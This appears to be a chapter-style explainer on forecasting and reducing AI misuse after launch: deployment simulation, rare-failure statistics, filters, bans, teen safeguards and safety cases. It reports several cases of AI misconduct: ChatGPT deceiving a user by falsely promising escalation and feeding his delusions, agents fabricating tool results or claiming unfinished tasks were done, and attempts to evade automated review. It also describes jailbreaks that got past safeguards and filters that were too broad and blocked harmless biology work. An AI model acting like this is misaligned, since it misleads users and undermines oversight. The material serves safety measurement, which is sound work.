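For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. OpenAI suspects this was mainly because it generated the simulated replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed the problem. Unlike what users ask, this kind of fault is within engineers' control.

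This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in the same app. The small error from changed conversations shows that people used two similar products in similar ways. It isn't evidence that usage would stay similar after a major redesign.

In a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. This suggests using the most recent conversations available for predictions, although some of the variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks.

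### Simulating tools

Realistic test environments are hardest to build for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent may search the web, edit files and send requests hundreds of times in one task, and each result affects what it does next. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted files or leaked private data.

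OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model simulate the tools. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that its employees had given to agents. The simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool results. It also had read-only access to live services.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers had another model pick the real transcript from pairs of one real and one simulated. Without the extra information, the model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing. A better detector might still find differences, and the test covered employees' coding work rather than a consumer product that can take actions such as sending emails or buying things.

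### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so nobody else can run the full method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, in a companion post titled *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to share their chats.

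The researchers had newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT's real traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent conversations. Estimates from WildChat also showed correctly which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

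That is a surprisingly good result for data two to three years old. Predictions this accurate would let an outside researcher distinguish a problem that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but would not reliably show whether a new model was slightly safer than the last. Across a wider set of models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so some errors could be large.

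Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which may identify a statement in its reply as false. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for replies that concealed uncertainty.

WildChat is much less useful for predicting behaviour linked to agents. On six such categories, including fabricated tool results and false claims to have finished a task, prediction errors were about 37 times as large as on the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Conversations this short give a model few chances to mishandle a long task.

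Researchers can also use a public dataset to compare companies, which can't share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They got almost the same order with a second judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

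Only OpenAI can compare the WildChat estimates with its real traffic, so outsiders can't check any of this. Nobody has published a similar check for other companies' models, and WildChat may predict OpenAI's rates unusually well because its conversations were originally held with OpenAI's models.

### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a chatbot that receives 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would still happen almost 500 times a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release because so many people use these models.

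In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a message that it refuses once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the message's elicitation probability. It is useful to a developer even if every reply in the test was safe, because a message with a one in 1,000 chance of failure is more worrying than one with a one in a billion chance.

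Most of the danger usually comes from the few messages with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of messages is likely to include riskier ones. Jones and colleagues define Q(n) as the elicitation probability reached or exceeded by only one message in n, so Q(1,000) is roughly the elicitation probability of the riskiest message in a set of 1,000.

They found that Q(n) tends to grow in a regular way, following a power law:

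−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are positive constants that the developer estimates from the test. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so Q(n) rises towards 1.

The power law comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, such as the worst flood in a century. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest messages, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for p gives the power law.

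Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares its method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to estimate how cold it is further down.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 messages that ask for help with a poison. The tenth riskiest has a one in 100 million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest has a one in a million chance. These two probabilities estimate Q(100) and Q(1,000). A real forecast would use the ten highest values, but two are enough to show the calculation.

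In base 10, −log Q falls from 8 to 6 as n rises from 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by 0.75. The rest of the table continues this pattern.

| Number of messages (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance for the riskiest message | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
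| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

If the developer had generated one reply to each of the 1,000 messages, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that among a million such messages, at least one will probably get the harmful answer about once in every 340 attempts. A person who found that message could get the answer by sending it several hundred times.

The same curve can help estimate the chance that at least one reply among many will be harmful, even when each message carries little risk. If people sent 100,000 messages and each had a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 63%.

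### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote up to 100,000 requests about each substance. They made forecasts from small subsets of the requests and compared the forecasts with the riskiest request in much larger subsets. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

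Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts missed by several orders of magnitude. Some of the true probabilities were so small that even a huge miss would make no practical difference. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

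A tenfold error may be acceptable if the forecast is one in a billion and the developer would act only at one in 1,000. It is a bigger problem when the forecast is near that threshold. In the worked example, a tenfold error either way would put the riskiest of a million messages anywhere between one in 34 and one in 3,400.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the probabilities it assigned to each word. This measure understates the risk, because a model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated many replies to each request and looked for a key piece of information in any wording. The forecasts were still accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

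Jones and colleagues also assume that the requests in the test resemble the ones people will send later. They used an AI model to generate the requests, and compared test requests only with more requests from the same source. Real attackers learn from refusals and change their approach, which could make the forecasts too low.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on the method by trying to train agents whose rare failures are easier to forecast.

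### Making a rare failure common

Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for each message, but measuring a very small one directly requires generating a very large number of replies. If a message has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a developer that generated 500 replies would have only about a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, presented a cheaper way at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They use importance sampling, an established statistical technique for rare events. First they adjust the model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They generate replies from that version, and then give each harmful reply a weight to correct for having made it more likely:

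weight = chance that the real model writes this reply ÷ chance that the unsafe version writes it

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the total number of replies. Suppose 100 of the unsafe version's 500 replies are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000.

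In tests on small models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Their experiments also show that a single reply per message is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply. When they generated 10,000 replies to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

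Small changes in wording can matter even more. Rewording one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, with little change in meaning, raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%. So a precise estimate for one version of a request may be a poor guide to the risk when the next person words it differently. The researchers therefore measured many rewordings and, like Jones and colleagues, used extreme value theory to predict the worst risk among requests they had not measured.

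The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which most people outside its developer don't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single messages and on models that don't reason before answering. The estimate can also be wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the real model. For example, if the real model sometimes leaks a recipe inside a story, but the unsafe version always gives it as a list, the sample will contain few or no stories and the estimate will probably be too low.

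Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) ran into this problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, with longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways. Their method compares a model before and after safety training, then reverses the effect of the training until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate at that point and how fast the rate is changing, then extrapolates back to the real model. With about 1,000 labelled replies, it could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly.

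In one of their examples, a small model wrote code to check a password-like secret and occasionally produced a version that could leak information to an attacker. A sample of 2,000 replies typically contained no failures before or after safety training, so a developer could not have told whether the training had helped. The researchers note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a 0.0% rate for attempts to get around an automated review. Like a traffic sample that contains no cases, that result sets only an upper limit on the true rate.

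Methods that estimate the risk of a given message still need traffic data to predict the rate of harm. A message with a one in 100 chance of a harmful answer leads to about 10,000 such answers a year if people send it a million times that year, and probably none if they send it once.

### Requests that old traffic does not contain

All of these forecasts depend on messages like the ones people will send after launch, but a new feature can change what people send. In the earlier image-editor example, replaying requests from before the one-click button was added would have predicted only a fifth of the harmful images that followed, even though the model had not changed.

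Replaying more old conversations gives a more precise estimate only for the old product. Importance sampling can make rare replies appear more often, but neither technique can add requests that nobody has made yet. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that their method can handle sudden changes in what a model lets people do.

A more capable model can have the same effect without any change to the app. People who gave up on asking a chatbot to clone a voice or break into an account because the old model couldn't do it may try again when they hear that the new one can. Their requests would be missing from recent traffic.

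A developer can supplement a replay with assumptions about new requests. Suppose the replay predicts five failures per 100,000 replies, and tests suggest that the model will fail in 1% of replies involving a new feature. If the feature accounts for 2% of all replies, the overall rate will be about 25 per 100,000. If it accounts for 0.2%, the rate will be about seven. The replay contributes about five failures in both cases, so the forecast depends mainly on a guess about how popular the feature will be.

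Jones and colleagues suggest replacing that guess with real requests from a small beta test. But early testers may be more enthusiastic or better behaved than later users, and abusers may need time to discover what a feature can do. The researchers also propose updating the forecast during the launch as new messages arrive. The forecast would then depend less on old traffic, but the first warning would come only after people had started using the feature.

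## Choosing whether to act on users, the model or the product

A developer who forecasts that a harm will become more common still has to decide whether to act on users, the model or the product. Each option lowers a different factor of the risk formula and burdens different people.

| Option | Factor it mainly lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or ban accounts | Share of harmful requests | Some innocent people lose access |
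| Verify people before giving them access | Share of harmful requests | Delay, less privacy, and exclusion of people without credentials |
| Train the model to give safe partial answers | Pass-through rate and harm per output | Experts get less detail than they need |
| Filter requests and answers | Pass-through rate | Filters block some harmless requests |
| Add friction, such as a warning | Share of harmful requests | A short delay for many users |
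| Change a default | Depends on the setting | Some users have to change it back |
| Withhold a feature | Number of uses | Everyone loses the feature |

Mistaken actions against users vary widely in how much harm they do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced "interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help". A child-protection researcher who gets a message like this by mistake can read it and carry on, but one whose account the company bans by mistake may lose months of work.

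### Why most flagged accounts belong to innocent people

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 10,000 of them are abusers. A detection system flags 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Other users | 99,990 | 99,890,010 | 99,990,000 |
| Total | 108,990 | 99,891,010 | 100,000,000 |

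Only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to abusers (9,000 ÷ 108,990). False flags also distort estimates of how common a rare kind of request is. A company can correct that total for false flags, but the correction doesn't show which accounts to ban.

Catching more abusers would barely raise the share of flagged users who are abusers. Even with perfect detection, that share would rise only to 9% if the false alarm rate stayed the same. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold instead would raise it to 47%.

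If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban about 11 innocent people for each abuser. That makes sense only if stopping one abuser prevents at least 11 times as much harm as a wrongful ban causes. The company might accept that rate of wrongful bans to stop people sexually extorting children, but not to stop people writing fake restaurant reviews.

It could instead wait for a second flag. Two flags would catch 8,100 abusers and only about 100 innocent people if the errors were independent, but errors tend to repeat. For example, a crime novelist who triggers the system once will probably trigger it again.

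The usual answer is to have people check the flagged accounts. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) says the company combines automated systems with human review. If each account took ten minutes to review, checking all 108,990 flagged accounts would take about 18,000 hours. Finishing in a week would require about 600 reviewers, each reading for 30 hours.

OpenAI's chat review team appears to be much too small for its workload. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that must go through millions of messages and "cannot keep up". It also raises a privacy concern, since one reviewer felt as if she was reading people's diaries for a living. Slow review can still work against a scammer who uses the same account for months, but it may not help someone in immediate danger.

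Flags are also of little use if nobody acts on them. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him it would escalate the conversation for review. The fault lay in the chatbot's replies, so banning Brooks would have been the wrong response.

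### Training the model to give safe partial answers

Retraining the model changes its replies, so the company doesn't have to decide which users are abusers. OpenAI used a method it calls safe completions to train GPT-5 to base its replies on whether the answer is safe instead of on the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*.

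The older approach of training a model to either comply or refuse has a weakness. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, gave a full answer to a request for technical details about setting off a firework composition from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem. It refused when the same information was requested in more suspicious wording. An abuser could therefore get the answer by sounding professional.

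The new training teaches the model to choose between three kinds of reply:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general information but leaves out details that would help someone cause harm;
- a refusal with a short reason and safer alternatives, if even a partial answer would be dangerous.

The model then practises on many requests, and other models score its replies. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

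r = h × s

Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of well-known methods but not a practical guide. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step guide to stealing one model of car | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
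| Overview of common methods | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a seriously unsafe answer. If OpenAI added them instead, the step-by-step guide would score 1.0 and the flat refusal 1.1, so training would favor the refusal only slightly.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the older version, which was trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the older one in 30%, with the rest tied. In automated grading, the new version was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though its extra failures were probably less severe.

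GPT-5's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

Partial answers have drawbacks. A licensed fireworks technician who needs exact figures gets a checklist and a suggestion to consult the manufacturer. A malicious user with enough patience might also piece together a dangerous answer from many general ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. That may suit a developer who doesn't trust the model to judge how much detail is safe.

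### Claude Fable and Mythos: one model under two sets of rules

A company can use filters and access rules to give people different levels of help from the same model. Anthropic still releases one model as two products, as it did in June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

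When Fable's filters flag a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model is normally Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 for biology requests.

The average user loses little performance to safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, while Mythos scored 75.3%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a larger gap for the previous version on a different test, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 because its cybersecurity filters interrupted unrelated tasks.

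Filters can have a low overall interruption rate and still interrupt one group of users in most of their sessions. Suppose biologists account for 40 of every 1,000 sessions, and the filters interrupt 36 of those sessions and 10 of the other 960. The overall rate is 4.6%, but the rate for biologists is 90%.

Anthropic wanted to release the first Fable model quickly in June 2026, so it accepted "overly broad safeguards" and sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users complained that the filters blocked harmless questions and sometimes stopped their work partway through.

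Biology requests are hard to filter because useful and dangerous work can look alike. Constantin notes that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules its classifier follows, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in testing, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That is a large benefit for legitimate users, but the figure doesn't measure whether more dangerous requests now get through.

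Hidden filters also cause resentment. Anthropic originally didn't tell users that Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced AI models. It expected the limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but made them visible after complaints and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". When a filter is visible, abusers know when to try something else, but legitimate users can report mistakes.

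Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, and found none. Within weeks of the launch, someone found a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. They returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

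A filter that blocks 99% of attempts works much better alongside account bans. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closed the account after five attempts, the chance would fall to 5%. But someone who could open 20 accounts could still make 100 attempts, so bans work only if new accounts are hard to get.

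The fallback model that handles risky requests can also be a weakness. Paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests on the 5.1 models, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model. A company that sends risky requests to another model therefore has to secure that model too.

With verified access, the company checks only the people who apply, so it doesn't have to find a few abusers among millions of users. Suppose 5,000 people apply and 50 of them have harmful aims. If the checks catch 90% of those 50 and wrongly reject 5% of the rest, the company admits five abusers and turns away about 250 legitimate applicants. These may include students and independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them. Verification also can't prevent an approved user from sharing an account, as happened with the reseller in Anthropic's threat report.

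Every Fable user also loses some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days by default to look for attacks spread across many requests. It is developing a system that would let business customers store this data themselves.

### ChatGPT for Teens

Changing the product makes most sense when the people at risk are a recognisable group of users, such as teenagers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for people aged 13 to 17. According to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), the company committed to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging real-world support, treating "teens like teens" and being open about how the system should behave. OpenAI also said the chatbot would not suggest it had personal feelings for the user or imply that it was conscious.

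The teen version built on protections from 2025. OpenAI estimates each user's age and uses the under-18 settings when it isn't sure. This default is sensible because an adult can prove their age to get the missing features, while a child treated as an adult may never report the mistake. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious self-harm.

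On 7 October 2026 Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that some protections worked, including the refusal to take part in explicit sexual role-play, but others did not, including alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The chatbot still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, counts failures in five key areas.

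OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. This could explain the missing alerts, but it explains the friendly manner and the poor support in a crisis less well, unless the teen version was not yet active either. If the controls do take time to start working, parents need to know that, or they will assume their child is protected from the first day.

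Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. It still recommended that OpenAI limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer a safe version for teenagers. The same week, OpenAI published its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

In November another non-profit group published *Safety Not Found*, a report on its tests with simulated child users. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses harmful, and 82% when testers used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) says the chatbot wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old and failed to alert parents in almost all cases.

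The group has an interest in the outcome, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. But two organisations have now reported that the alerts failed, which makes a set-up error less likely.

Alerts are difficult to get right for the same reason as bans. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a week, the rate OpenAI has estimated for all ChatGPT users. If the system detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would flag 1,350 teenagers in danger and about 1,000 who were not. About 57% of the flags would be correct, compared with 8% in the earlier example, because the problem is 15 times as common here.

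OpenAI has human reviewers check a case before alerting a parent, which reduces false alarms but delays the alert. A false alarm can do harm, for example if a teenager stops confiding in anyone. But a missed crisis can be fatal, so the company should accept many more false alarms for parental alerts than for account bans.

### Why a test failure rate is not prevalence

The testers chose the prompts, so the 41% figure, like OpenAI's scores on hard prompts, does not measure how often ChatGPT fails in real use. If one in 10,000 messages from teenagers resembled the test prompts and ChatGPT failed on 41% of those, about four in every 100,000 replies to teenagers would be harmful.

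The 82% figure also depends on how teenagers behave. The combined failure rate would be about 45% if 10% of the teenagers who sent such messages used the group's techniques, and about 62% if half of them did.

The test results would matter even if the prevalence were low, because a parent whose child is thinking about suicide needs to know how ChatGPT responds in that situation. OpenAI needs the failure rate from the tests to judge how well the safeguard works, and the prevalence to estimate how many children those failures affect.

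### How to choose

Severity, concentration, displacement and the burden on legitimate users can each change which option is best.

The more severe the harm, the more legitimate requests a company can justify blocking to prevent it. This is why Anthropic could defend blocking most biology requests for a few weeks, while blocking most cooking questions to prevent a few bad recipes would be unreasonable. Severe harm also calls for measures that stop the first successful misuse, because banning someone who has already obtained help with a pathogen may come too late.

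Account bans work best when a few people cause most of the harm. If an image app produces 10,000 abusive images a month and 50 accounts make 8,000 of them, banning those accounts could prevent up to 80% of the abusive images. If instead 10,000 people each make one image on impulse and never try again, banning them afterwards prevents nothing, and removing a one-click button or adding a warning would probably help more.

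Displacement means that people move elsewhere and carry on. If half of the banned image-makers opened new accounts and resumed at the same rate, the 80% reduction would shrink to 40%. If they all moved to another company's app, the first company would still see an 80% reduction, but the victims would be no better off.

The proposal to limit ChatGPT to adults has the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants legal duties for chatbot companies, warns in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that teenagers may turn to chatbots with fewer safeguards. It cites the popularity of companion apps that allow romantic or sexual role-play.

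Suppose 100 teenagers in crisis would get 41 harmful replies from ChatGPT and 80 from a less careful app. Excluding these teenagers from ChatGPT would reduce harmful replies only if fewer than about half of them switched to the other app. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many would. The possibility that they would switch is also a reason to set rules for the whole industry, since a law covering both apps would leave them fewer unsafe alternatives.

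The burden on legitimate users depends on how many people a measure affects, how much they lose and how easily they can correct a mistake. Consent rules for faces, like those in Sora 2, mainly inconvenience people who want to use someone else's likeness. A broad biology filter affects doctors, students and patients who have done nothing unusual.

The table applies these considerations to some typical problems.

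| Problem | Deciding consideration | Sensible first response |
|---|---|---|
| A spam operation with 50 accounts | A few accounts do most of the harm | Ban the accounts and make new ones harder to open |
| Help with designing a dangerous virus | One success could be catastrophic | Broad filters, with verified access for researchers |
| Impulsive fake nudes made with one click | Many people, each doing it once or twice | Remove the button or block all nude images |
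| A chatbot that encourages delusions | The users are victims, and the model is at fault | Retrain the model and limit very long sessions in the meantime |

A developer will often need more than one response. Retraining takes time, so a product change or a filter can limit the damage until the new model is ready.

### A safety case that combines the safeguards

Bans, filters and training are hard to compare because each has its own measure of success. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a common measure in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, based on how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs aims to show that an AI assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

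The proposal applies to models that are already capable enough to help with a serious attack. The developer would work through these steps:

1. Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need the assistant to answer.
2. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get answers. The developer records how long each success takes.
3. The developer adds the time that bans would cost. It doesn't actually ban the red team, which would interrupt the test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
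4. A mathematical model converts the total delay into a change in expected harm.

The expected harm in any scenario is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The harm added by the assistant is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

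Safeguards enter through p(t). If r requests take an attacker r/Q days without safeguards, and getting around the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but needs longer. Many give up before they get there.

Suppose the safeguards triple the time an attacker needs for each step. In three months, the attacker would get only as far as they would have in one month with an unprotected assistant. The chances of success below are hypothetical.

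| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.45% | 3.0% | 0.92% |

With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $4.5 million a year with no assistant, $30 million with an unprotected one and $9.2 million with safeguards. The safeguards reduce the expected harm added by the assistant from $25.5 million to $4.7 million a year, so the developer can launch if T is $5 million.

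A small change in the inputs would reverse that conclusion. With 12 attempts a year instead of ten, the added harm would be $5.6 million and the developer could not launch. Most of the numbers come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that it is still better than having no model. With a model, a critic can dispute a particular number instead of the whole decision.

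The safety case also continues after launch. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including jailbreaks that people share online or sell. If the estimated risk is heading towards the threshold T, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In an example simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold because attackers needed time to use it. In a real case, Anthropic suspended Fable and Mythos after safeguards failed, although the US government had already intervened.

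The one-month limit would be too long for harms that take only a few requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such threats to future work. They also consider only inexperienced attackers with less than $30,000, so their example wouldn't cover the well-resourced groups that worry Anthropic. Nor does it cover much of the everyday harm from consumer products, such as when someone makes a fake nude of a classmate in a minute, or when the user is a teenager in crisis who isn't trying to defeat any safeguards.

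## Finding the cause when harm rises after launch

Safeguards that were adequate at launch may stop being enough, and the best response depends on why. If a chatbot writes twice as many scam messages because a few criminal groups have discovered it, the developer should ban their accounts. If the increase came from an update that weakened the model's training, banning users won't fix the fault.

Sometimes only the measurement has changed, as when Instagram's nudity figures rose after Meta changed its reviewers' training. A developer can check for this by having the current grader relabel a sample from before the rise. If the old sample now shows the higher rate too, a change in grading probably caused the rise.

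### Splitting a rise between requests and safeguards

Suppose the rise is real, and an image editor's figures have changed like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of edits with a harmful request | 0.2% | 1% |
| Pass-through rate | 5% | 8% |
| Share of edits that produce a harmful image | 0.01% | 0.08% |

The last row is the product of the other two, as in the risk formula. The harm rate has risen by 0.07 percentage points, and the developer wants to know how much of the increase came from each factor.

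The split between requests and the pass-through rate depends on which changes first, as with the one-click button and the public feed. Requests account for 57% of the rise if they change first, and 91% if the pass-through rate changes first.

A common solution is to multiply the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's old and new values:

- requests: (1% − 0.2%) × 6.5% = 0.052 points, or 74% of the rise
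- pass-through: (8% − 5%) × 0.6% = 0.018 points, or 26% of the rise

This midpoint method averages the results from the two orders, and its parts always add up to the whole change. It is a convention, though, and another method, which compares the logarithms of the two multipliers (5 for requests and 1.6 for pass-through), attributes 77% of the change to requests and 23% to pass-through.

These percentages do not show how much harm the developer would remove by reversing one change. Returning the pass-through rate to 5% would cut the current harm rate by 38%, from 0.08% to 0.05%. Returning requests to 0.2% would cut it by 80%, to 0.016%. The two cuts add up to more than 100% because the harm rate is the product of the request rate and the pass-through rate.

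### Why the split is not proof of cause

The calculation shows which number changed but not why. A new button, a news story or a rival app's closure could each have caused the rise in harmful requests, even though the rise might look like a change in users.

The pass-through rate can also rise when the safeguards have not changed. Suppose they let through 2% of blunt requests to undress someone and 12% of requests that describe the same result indirectly. If indirect requests grow from 30% to 60% of the total, the overall pass-through rate rises from 5% to 8%. The developer can test for this by sending the same set of requests to the old and new versions of the product. In its deployment simulations, OpenAI used a similar comparison to separate the effects of changed conversations from those of a faulty test environment.

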